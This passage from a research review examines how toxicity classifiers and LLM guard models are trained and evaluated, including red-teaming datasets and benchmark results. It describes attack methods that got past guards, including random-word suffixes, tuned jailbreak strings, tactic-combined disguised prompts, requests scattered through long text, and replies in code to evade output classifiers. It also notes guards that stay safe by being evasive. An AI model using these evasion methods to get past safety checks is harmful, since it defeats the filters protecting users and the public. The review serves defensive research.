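3. Feed the model's internal representation of each word into a toxicity classifier. The classifier receives these representations instead of a corrected sentence, so a wrong guess about one word needn't settle the verdict.

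The table gives recall on Wikipedia comments, in percent:

| Classifier | Unaltered comments | Attacked comments | Attacked comments, after training on noised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| With the denoising model | 89.4 | 59.7 | 73.3 |
| Average of the two | – | 72.5 | 79.9 |

The denoising model was no better than BERT against the combined attack. It did better against altered spelling (64% to 61%) but worse against added text (81% to 88%), which was a reason to average the two classifiers' scores. Without training on noised text, the average had higher recall but more false alarms, and its F1 was slightly lower than that of either classifier alone. With that training, the average had an F1 of 62.8, compared with 61.4 for BERT, a small improvement for the trouble of running a second model.

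A recent system gives the job of restoring the text to a large language model. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, have the model suggest what an altered message originally meant and point out any signs of toxicity. The classifier then combines its representation of the message, x, with its representation of these suggestions, a:

combined = (x + w × a) / (1 + w)

The classifier calculates the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each message. If w is 0, the classifier ignores the suggestions, and if w is 1, it gives them the same weight as the message.

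ContiGuard also retrains the classifier whenever a new kind of alteration appears. To keep the classifier from forgetting the old kinds, it stores some earlier examples and penalises the new classifier for representing them differently from the old one. Kang and colleagues found that ContiGuard beat both existing toxicity detectors and other methods of continual training. The classifier can still learn a new kind of alteration only after someone has noticed it and labelled examples.

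### Random words after a prompt

Adding unrelated text to the end of a message can defeat a classifier trained on human attacks. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* tested this by adding ten random words to every test message, which required no search and no knowledge of the classifier. The unsafe-class F1 of Xu and colleagues' 2021 classifier fell from 72.3 to 39.6 on average over seven test sets, and from 83.9 to 19.6 on the 2019 single-message attacks.

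The defence is to add noise during training too. The researchers copied their training conversations, added random words to the last message of each and kept the original label. In other versions the noise was a mixture of words and punctuation. They then trained a small classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, on both the originals and the noisy copies. It has 66 million parameters, about a fifth as many as Xu's, and reads the last eight turns of a conversation. The scores are average unsafe-class F1:

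| Classifier | Unaltered messages | With ten random words |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' | 72.3 | 39.6 |
| Shield without noise in training | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| Shield trained with ten random words | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| Shield trained with 20 words and punctuation marks | 75.0 | 73.3 |

Training with noise almost eliminated the weakness and cost about 2 points on unaltered messages.

A harder test used strings that a search program had tuned to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. With these strings, the open chatbot Vicuna complied 91% of the time. With the Shield in front of Vicuna, the attack succeeded 67% of the time if the Shield was trained without noise, 61% if it was trained with random words, and 40% if it was trained with 20 words and punctuation marks. The last kind of noise looked most like the tuned strings, which suggests that the defence works best when the developer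 knows roughly what the attack will look like.

Even the 40% may be optimistic about security, because the program had tuned the strings against the chatbot, not the Shield. But the test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even an irrelevant one, so some of the successes were probably invalid.

### Toxic and harmless statements from a language model

Altering existing insults produces few new ideas. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 new statements about 13 minority groups, half from toxic prompts and half from harmless ones. About 98% contain no profanity or slurs. The even split within each group was meant to stop classifiers from treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity.

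For each group, the researchers collected 20 to 50 toxic examples and as many harmless ones, and showed GPT-3 five at a time so that it would write another in the same style. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a classifier to steer the writing. At each step, the program scored possible next words like this:

score = 0.5 × log(probability of the word according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log(probability of the desired verdict according to the classifier)

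The desired verdict was "harmless" with toxic examples and "toxic" with harmless ones, so the program favoured toxic statements that the classifier would miss and harmless statements that it would wrongly flag.

Steering can also remove the toxicity. When both methods used the same toxic prompts, people judged 68% of the unsteered statements and 40% of the steered ones to be toxic. In a larger sample, where the two methods used different prompts, the figures were 58% for unsteered statements and 67% for steered ones, so the effect of steering is uncertain. In both samples, many statements that the dataset labels toxic did not seem toxic to the people who checked them. The checkers also made some mistakes, such as judging a statement that praised a misogynistic movement to be non-toxic, probably because they didn't recognise the movement's name.

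Even with these noisy labels, training on ToxiGen improved two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa. The scores are AUC, on which 0.5 is chance:

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
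| Vidgen and colleagues' attacks (human-written) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, checked by people | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The classifiers became very good at classifying GPT-3's statements but only moderately better at classifying people's. They had probably learned a lot about how GPT-3 writes in response to each kind of prompt.

### Switching off parts of the classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga propose a defence that needs no retraining. The BERT and RoBERTa models they used each have 144 attention heads, small components that pass information between words. The researchers switched off one head at a time, identified the two that contributed most to successful attacks and left those off. On Wikipedia comments, accuracy on attacked text rose from 0% to 66% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell by less than 1 percentage point.

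These gains are doubtful because only 583 of the 7,400 attacked comments were toxic, and an attack could also succeed by making the classifier flag a harmless comment. The attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 88% of the successes were false alarms. A program that never flagged anything would have classified all of those harmless comments correctly. The removed heads also seem important for detecting toxicity. On a test set in which 90% of the comments were toxic, removing them lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 37 points.

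They also trained classifiers on ToxiGen, where about half the attacked texts were toxic. Adding attacked text to the training data raised accuracy on attacks to 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, compared with 29% and 30% from switching off heads, and did not reduce performance on ordinary text. But the test contained only texts that the original classifier had misclassified, and random guessing would get about half of those right.

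### Machine and human attacks compared

Programs generate successful attacks much faster than people do. One version of ToxicTrap attacked about 5,300 Wikipedia comments in 16 minutes, and nearly all the attacks succeeded. Redwood's contractors needed 13 minutes to find a single failure in Redwood's first classifier, even with a tool. The classifiers and goals were different, so the comparison is rough.

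Generating attacks by machine saves less work when someone has to check the results. Zhu and colleagues needed about 6,000 hand-labelled examples just to train their filters. People who write attacks also make mistakes, but they know what they meant to say.

The two methods also find different weaknesses. A program that edits existing messages mostly reveals how much a classifier depends on exact spelling and wording. It is unlikely to produce many insults like those the 2019 crowdworkers wrote, which often relied on negation, figures of speech or context. Language models can write new insults, but ToxiGen's started from examples people had collected, as Redwood's paraphrases started from attacks contractors had written.

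Training on either human or machine attacks gives limited protection against the other kind. Ten random words undid most of what Xu's classifier had learned from human attacks. Training on ToxiGen's machine-generated text raised HateBERT from slightly below chance to 0.66 on Vidgen's human-written attacks, but raised RoBERTa only to 0.54. Bespalov's and Zhu's groups reported no tests of their retrained classifiers on human-written attacks, so it is unknown whether training on altered spelling and synonyms helps against them. Researchers could find out by training versions of the same classifier on equal numbers of human attacks, machine attacks or a mixture, then testing each version on new attacks from both people and programs.

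## User conversations, red-team data and synthetic data in current guard models

Developers train guard models on a mix of human and machine-written messages, but not in a way that shows which kind helps more. The models learn from tens of thousands of examples, compared with the 3,000 single-message attacks of 2019. These examples come from chatbot users, paid attackers and, increasingly, other language models. Human attackers now write a much smaller share of the data, but they still find kinds of attack that the generated data lack.

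### Choosing which user messages to label

A company with a popular language model has more real messages than it can label, and very few of them are unsafe. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation service. Of the user prompts sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Someone labelling prompts at random would have to read nearly 6,000, on average, to find one hateful threat.

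OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the messages that people label next:

1. Take a large random sample of messages from the live service, mask personal information and score every message with the newest classifier.
2. Select some messages at random, some that score above a threshold for an unsafe category, and some that score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
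3. Combine the three selections and reduce the influence of large groups of similar origin. Each group's weight is proportional to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another gets only 10 times the weight.

People label the result, the developers train a new classifier on it, and the cycle starts again.

Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 messages from a pool of 500,000 in each of three rounds. About 40% of the actively chosen messages were unsafe, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively chosen messages and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 examples per round compared with fewer than one. The classifier improved more in every category with active learning.

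They also measured what each source of data contributed. The scores below are AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gets a score equal to the fraction of test messages that are unsafe. The test messages came from OpenAI's traffic.

| Training data | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
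|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled production messages | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

Many of the synthetic examples came from templates that apply the same insulting description either to a group of people or to an object, much like label-flipping edits. These examples improved hate detection, but real traffic helped far more in all three categories. The classifier got worse when the researchers added twice as much generated text as they had labelled data and took its labels from the instructions used to generate it.

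Active learning can miss harmful messages that the classifier confidently scores as safe, which matters for robustness because adversarial raters write such messages. If the classifier gives a disguised insult a score of 0.02, the message is neither above the threshold nor close to 0.5, so only random selection could pick it up. OpenAI's staff attacked each new version themselves before release and found errors that the test data had not revealed. One version gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because much of the hateful training data consisted of short tweets. Another treated dislike of black cats as racial hatred. The team wrote synthetic examples to correct such errors, but Markov and colleagues say that attacking every version by hand doesn't scale.

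### What people type into a public chatbot

Older toxicity classifiers do badly on messages to chatbots, even when users aren't trying to fool them. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 opening prompts that people sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023, of which about 7.1% were toxic. Unlike people on social media, who mostly state their views, chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look polite.

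Four of the researchers did the labelling themselves. They cut the work by about 60% by assuming that prompts with very low Perspective scores were harmless. In a trial, this screen missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, but with so few examples the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, and the missed prompts would be the subtle ones.

The table shows results, in percent, on the human-labelled prompts. The last column is recall on jailbreaks, which here are prompts that try to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text.

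| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Perspective missed 97% of the toxic prompts. HateBERT caught most of them, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, so flagging prompts at random would have been slightly more precise. New thresholds probably wouldn't have made the two commercial services work well, since Lin and colleagues found no threshold in the trial at which such services separated toxic from harmless prompts well.

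About 5,000 prompts from the same chatbot were enough to train a much better classifier. Its test prompts came from the same site and the same two weeks as its training prompts, which gave it an advantage, but the classifiers trained on the older datasets did worse despite having much more training data. ConvAbuse, which contains abuse that people had directed at earlier chatbots, was the best of the six older datasets on its own. Training on it gave an F1 of 51.6, higher than training on all six together.

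Jailbreaks made up 1.75% of the prompts, or about a quarter of the toxic ones, so some users of a public chatbot will attack it without being asked or paid. Their attacks show what people really try, but a developer can collect them only after release and has to find them among thousands of ordinary requests.

### Anthropic's paid attackers

Developers can collect attacks before release by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's chatbots, nearly seven times as many conversations as the BlenderBot dataset of 2021. The attackers were 324 American crowdworkers, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

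Workers first wrote a sentence or two about what they planned to try. At every turn the chatbot offered two replies, giving the worker two chances of finding a failure, and the worker continued with the more harmful one. Each choice also became a training example for a model that scores how harmless a reply is. Anthropic used that model to pick the safest of 16 candidate replies, or as the reward when training the chatbot. Picking the safest reply made the chatbot hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues say it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

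The attacks were less varied than one would expect from their number. About 50 workers wrote 80% of them, and some reused a template, changing only the target group and the first letter of the insult they asked for. Raters also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 for a yes-or-no rating. Nobody asked the chatbot to write malicious code, and Anthropic's staff found a role-play attack that could defeat its safety training and did not appear in the workers' data. Hiring more crowdworkers might not have filled these gaps, because the instructions deliberately let workers choose their attacks, and workers earned more by finishing quickly.

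### From red-team transcripts to Llama Guard

Anthropic collected these attacks to make chatbots safer, but other developers soon used them to train guard models. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) kept only the first human message of each conversation they used. One of Meta's language models wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled the prompt and the reply separately. The final dataset had 13,997 examples, three quarters of them for training.

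Discarding the later turns removed much of what made these attacks adversarial, because an opening message shows what an attacker wanted but usually not how they adapted after a refusal. None of the workers had been trying to fool Llama Guard, which didn't exist yet. Meta therefore mainly got a broad collection of harmful requests in people's own words.

Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its input contains a list of unsafe categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories that apply. The probability of the first word serves as a score.

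Inan and colleagues varied the list of categories during training so that the model would follow the list instead of memorising it. Sometimes they removed categories unrelated to the example, and sometimes they removed every category the example violated and changed its label to "safe". For instance, a request for help with a burglary is labelled "safe" if the list covers only sexual content and drugs. This lets a developer switch categories on and off without retraining.

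The scores are AUPRC:

| Test prompts | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's prompts is partly due to shared definitions, because the prompts came from the same dataset as its training examples, and Perspective has no categories for crime or weapons. On ToxicChat, which none of the three had trained on, the lead was small. When the researchers then trained Llama Guard on ToxicChat, it needed only a fifth of the data to match an ordinary Llama model trained on all of it. Its earlier training evidently helped with the task in general, even if it was not yet suited to ToxicChat's users.

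### Doubtful messages in Aegis

Nvidia started from similar material in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), which took human prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had the language model Mistral write replies. Twelve annotators labelled the conversations, with at least three labels per conversation. They could label ambiguous conversations "Needs Caution", which was the most common label after "safe".

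The researchers trained Llama Guard further on 11,000 of these examples in two versions. The defensive version learned to treat doubtful messages as unsafe, and the permissive version learned to treat them as safe. The scores are F1:

| Guard | Aegis test | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Defensive version | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
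| Permissive version | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The developer's treatment of doubtful messages changed the score by 4 to 9 points, and neither version was better in every case. Differences of that size between competing guards may therefore come from how their developers treat doubtful messages, and have little to do with how well the guards interpret a message.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose running several guards together and learning from feedback which one to trust. With K guards and T messages, the system's total loss exceeds that of the best single guard by at most an amount proportional to √(T log K), so the average excess per message shrinks towards zero as T grows. But this bound is only relative to the best guard, so it doesn't protect against an attack that fools all of them.

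### People's tactics in machine-written prompts

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, rely much more on synthetic data. About 87% of their 86,759 training examples are machine-written, 11% come from earlier collections that annotators wrote, including Anthropic's red-team data, and 2% are prompts from real chatbot users. The synthetic attacks, however, reuse tactics that people invented:

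1. OpenAI's moderation service searches two large collections of real conversations for prompts that may be harmful.
2. GPT-4 separates what each user wanted from the tactics they used to get it.
3. A program draws between two and seven tactics at random and uses them to disguise a plain request.

The researchers disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a guard can't classify a request as harmful just because it is disguised. For each request they generated both a refusal and a compliant reply. GPT-4 labelled the data, and in a check of 500 items its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators for 92% of prompts and 82% of replies.

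The first step probably misses some of the most effective tactics, because a prompt that gets past OpenAI's moderation service never enters the pool. In WildGuard's own tests, that service scored an F1 of only 6.8 on disguised prompts.

To see what each source contributed, Rao and colleagues removed one at a time and retrained the guard. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Removed from training | Disguised prompts | Prompts in public tests | Replies in public tests |
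|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |
| Disguised synthetic prompts | 77.1 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| Plain synthetic prompts | 85.7 | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| Real users' prompts | 84.6 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Annotators' prompts | 84.5 | 84.8 | 76.4 |

Real users' prompts were only 2% of the data, but removing them lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. Even a very large amount of generated text doesn't seem to replace a small amount of real traffic. Removing annotators' prompts also hurt performance, most of all in classifying replies, which is odd because those examples had no replies. The table gives one result for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

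As a filter on an open chatbot, WildGuard reduced the success rate of disguised harmful prompts from 79.8% to 2.4%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose only from 0% to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, the success rate was 53.1%. The comparison favours WildGuard, because the test prompts were produced by the same method of mining and recombining tactics as its training data. The result shows that WildGuard handles new combinations of familiar tactics, but the test doesn't cover newly invented ones.

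### Three models as a jury

Nvidia's *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) added more kinds of human and synthetic data. Its prompts came from a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared, two sets of risky requests, and Anthropic's data. The resulting dataset has 34,248 examples.

Annotators had labelled whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label might reflect only the user's request and not the reply. Three language models therefore voted on the reply alone in each conversation labelled unsafe. Mistral complied with many of the harmful requests, so the researchers also had another model write 5,200 refusals. Both steps improved the guard model, and the votes substantially improved its judgement of replies.

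The guard beat Llama Guard 3, which Meta had built from the same family of models. Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence for their data, which seems reasonable, but Meta hasn't released Llama Guard 3's training set, so nobody can identify which difference mattered. Google hasn't released ShieldGemma's training set either, so outsiders can't check how much human attackers contributed to either guard's data.

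### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers rely on synthetic data generated from written rules. They mainly guard against detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are not designed to detect toxicity. Their results may not carry over well to toxicity classifiers, because rules about weapons can list substances and processes, while an insult can use any words.

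*Constitutional Classifiers* describes the rules as a "constitution" that lists both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medications and school chemistry. The researchers turned these lists into training data in four steps:

1. A language model trained without safety restrictions writes requests for each item on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
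2. Programs and language models vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless messages to limit false alarms.

If a new danger appears, the developers can change the lists and generate new data instead of hiring annotators. The descriptions in the third step still come from attacks that people have already found. Without the permitted list, the classifiers block too many harmless questions about the same subjects.

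### Checking a reply as the chatbot writes it

The 2025 design had one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. Users expect to see a reply as the chatbot writes it, so the second classifier had to judge the reply before it was complete. After every token, it scored how likely the full reply was to be harmful, and the software stopped the chatbot once the score passed a threshold.

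The training examples have only one label for a whole reply, so the researchers compared that label with the prediction at every position:

loss = λ × (language-modelling loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the prediction after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is large when a confident prediction is wrong. The first term maintains the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and λ sets that term's weight.

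In use, a single high score ends the reply, and later low scores can't undo that. The researchers therefore trained on a mixture of the current score sₜ and the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × (highest score so far)

ω rose gradually from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the highest score alone from the start would have made training unstable, because the model would have learned from only one token in each reply.

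### Paid attacks on the first version

Anthropic then invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half as much of the expected detail as an unguarded model's answer.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Participants also found an error in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

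Many of the most successful attacks exploited the scoring system. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points, so the counts above probably overstate how much dangerous help people got. On the other hand, they were attacking the early filter, whose 44% refusal rate made it impractical.

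The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, which used techniques kept out of the training data. The chatbot's own safety training blocked 14%. Nobody paid people to attack this version, so the strong results against human attackers come from a different system than the low refusal rate.

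### What further attacks changed in the design

Later attacks on the 2025 design led Anthropic to change what the classifiers read. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that worked. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through a long harmless text and has the chatbot reassemble it. In the other, the chatbot answers in a code or with substitute names, so the reply looks innocent to a classifier that reads it without the prompt. Such disguises also make the chatbot less capable. On a difficult science test, one lowered its accuracy from 74% to 32% and another lowered it to 49%. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that weaken the chatbot less.

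More examples might not have fixed the second weakness, because the classifier lacked the information it needed. The new version reads the reply together with the prompt, as the best conversation classifier of 2019 did. This made it more robust but took 50% more compute. The researchers then reduced the compute by running a lightweight classifier on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on the suspicious part, about 10%.

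In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the chatbot's own internal activations:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. The chatbot computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. On one pair of open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

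Labels posed a problem in training the probe because a harmful reply often starts harmlessly, and penalizing the probe for passing the opening would train it to flag ordinary text. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and then weighted each position's loss in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply still incurs a large one.

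If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. About 5.5% of real traffic went to the larger classifier in December 2025.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Reads reply with prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
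| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system also had the lowest rate of serious failures in paid red-teaming. It used about 40 times less compute than the second version and about 29 times less than the 2025 design, though some of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than the new design. It is also not known how many of the refused requests were dangerous. If real attempts to get help with weapons are much rarer than one in 2,000 requests, most refusals are still false alarms.

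The researchers also used human attacks directly in developing these systems. They tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by red-teamers whose work they had kept out of training, which implies that they trained it on other red-teamers' work. They also set the threshold of the lightweight first classifier so that it would flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

### Guards that read the rules when used

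Some newer guards can apply a set of rules without training examples for those rules. A developer gives the guard a written policy and the text to check, and the guard reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Llama Guard could already follow a changed list of categories, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, was trained to work from whatever policy it receives. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for subtle subjects, risks with too few labelled examples, and cases where a clear explanation matters more than speed.

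In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the hardest test gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger guard got 46.3% of texts right, the smaller 43.6%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5 43.2%. A guard can score this low even if it is usually right about each policy. With seven independent policies, a guard that was right 90% of the time on each would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

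On ToxicChat, using a short handwritten policy, the smaller version had an F1 of 79.9% and the larger 79.3%. Both scores look better than the 72.1% of the RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxicChat in 2023, although the tests may not have used the same prompts. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better on complex risks. This may be because a policy can explain a rule but not include enough borderline cases for the model to learn from.

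Reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its internal version to examine, and sometimes shows the user the reply before that version has finished. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the company's total computing in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The small classifiers still need training data, and if they miss an attack, the reasoning model never checks it against the policy.

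A guard model that follows written instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI tested whether its safeguard models would keep following a developer's rule when a user's message tried to make them ignore it. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the general models they were built from. The models were acting as chatbots in this test rather than judging text under a policy, so the results don't show how often such messages would change a moderation verdict.

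## How current guard models do on attacks they were not trained on

Most tests of guard models come from their developers and use prompts much like the training data. When independent researchers have tried new prompts, guards have caught most of the plainly harmful requests but missed many harmful ones that were worded innocently.

### Ten guards on old and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 came from published collections, including 500 ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and about half presented a harmful request as routine business or research.

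Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 points. Young argues that generalisation should matter more than overall accuracy when people choose a guard. But a small gap is not enough to show that a guard is good, because one that guessed at random would have no gap, and Granite was right only about half the time on either set.

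The gaps also depend on the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts make up nearly 40% of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts, so a guard that passes almost everything will score much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at detecting harmful prompts in both. Young's totals allow a rough correction. The figures are the percentage classified correctly, and the ranges reflect uncertainty about the 10 harmless new prompts.

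| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears, because the model missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop is still more than 50 points.

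Some errors came from the way the guards were set up. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instructions wrapped around the prompt. Nvidia's Nemotron guard answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Users don't normally see a guard's output, so the main danger is probably that the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as "safe".

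### Memorised prompts or harder ones

Young suspects that the guards' training data included the public test prompts, a problem known as contamination, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were worded more subtly than many of the public ones, which could produce the same gap.

The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way. Chance could affect the results more for particular kinds of attack, some of which had only 10 prompts. Some labels are also debatable. One of the sample prompts asks what protects against social engineering, which many people would consider a legitimate question, so a guard that lets it through may be right.

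*BELLS-O* provides evidence against memorisation as the main cause. Its 1,100 harmful prompts are deliberately unambiguous. About 40% came from existing datasets, and the rest were handwritten or machine-generated for the test. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. No guard could have memorised the machine-generated prompts, yet 20 of the 24 systems found them slightly easier than the others, so guards can evidently recognise a plain harmful request they have never seen.

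The researchers got the 94.9% figure by counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, the figure would have been 82.3%.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) reworded existing requests so that harmful ones looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. Llama Guard 3 separated the two kinds perfectly on familiar prompts, with an AUC of 1.00, but its AUC was only 0.81 on the reworded set. At a threshold where it flagged roughly one harmless reworded prompt in 20, it caught only 39.5% of the harmful ones. A change in wording alone can therefore cause a large drop in performance. This is probably the main reason for Young's results too, though memorisation may have added to the gap.

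A guard can also benefit from familiar data without having seen a single test prompt. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for one guard design trained separately on three datasets. The scores are unsafe-class F1:

| Training data | Aegis2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
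| WildGuard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test from the same source as its training data. On ToxicChat, the advantage was more than 13 points, even though the versions shared the same underlying model. A guard's ranking can therefore depend on whether its training data came from the same source as the test.

Machine-written tests can also favour a guard that is related to the model that wrote them. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model used as a guard scored a suspicious 97%. A different Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After the researchers had a third, unrelated model paraphrase those prompts, the guard's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Only 380 prompts had changed, so the guard's score on them must have fallen by about 9 points. It had apparently been responding to something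 in the other Mistral model's writing style.

### Hate speech compared with other harms

Young's new prompts mostly concern business, research and security, so they say little about toxicity. *BELLS-O* has a separate category for hate speech, which was the second hardest of its 11 categories. On average, the systems caught 73.3% of hateful prompts and 90.5% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives the percentage caught:

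| System | All harms | Hate speech | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| WildGuard | 92.5 | 83.0 | 97.0 |
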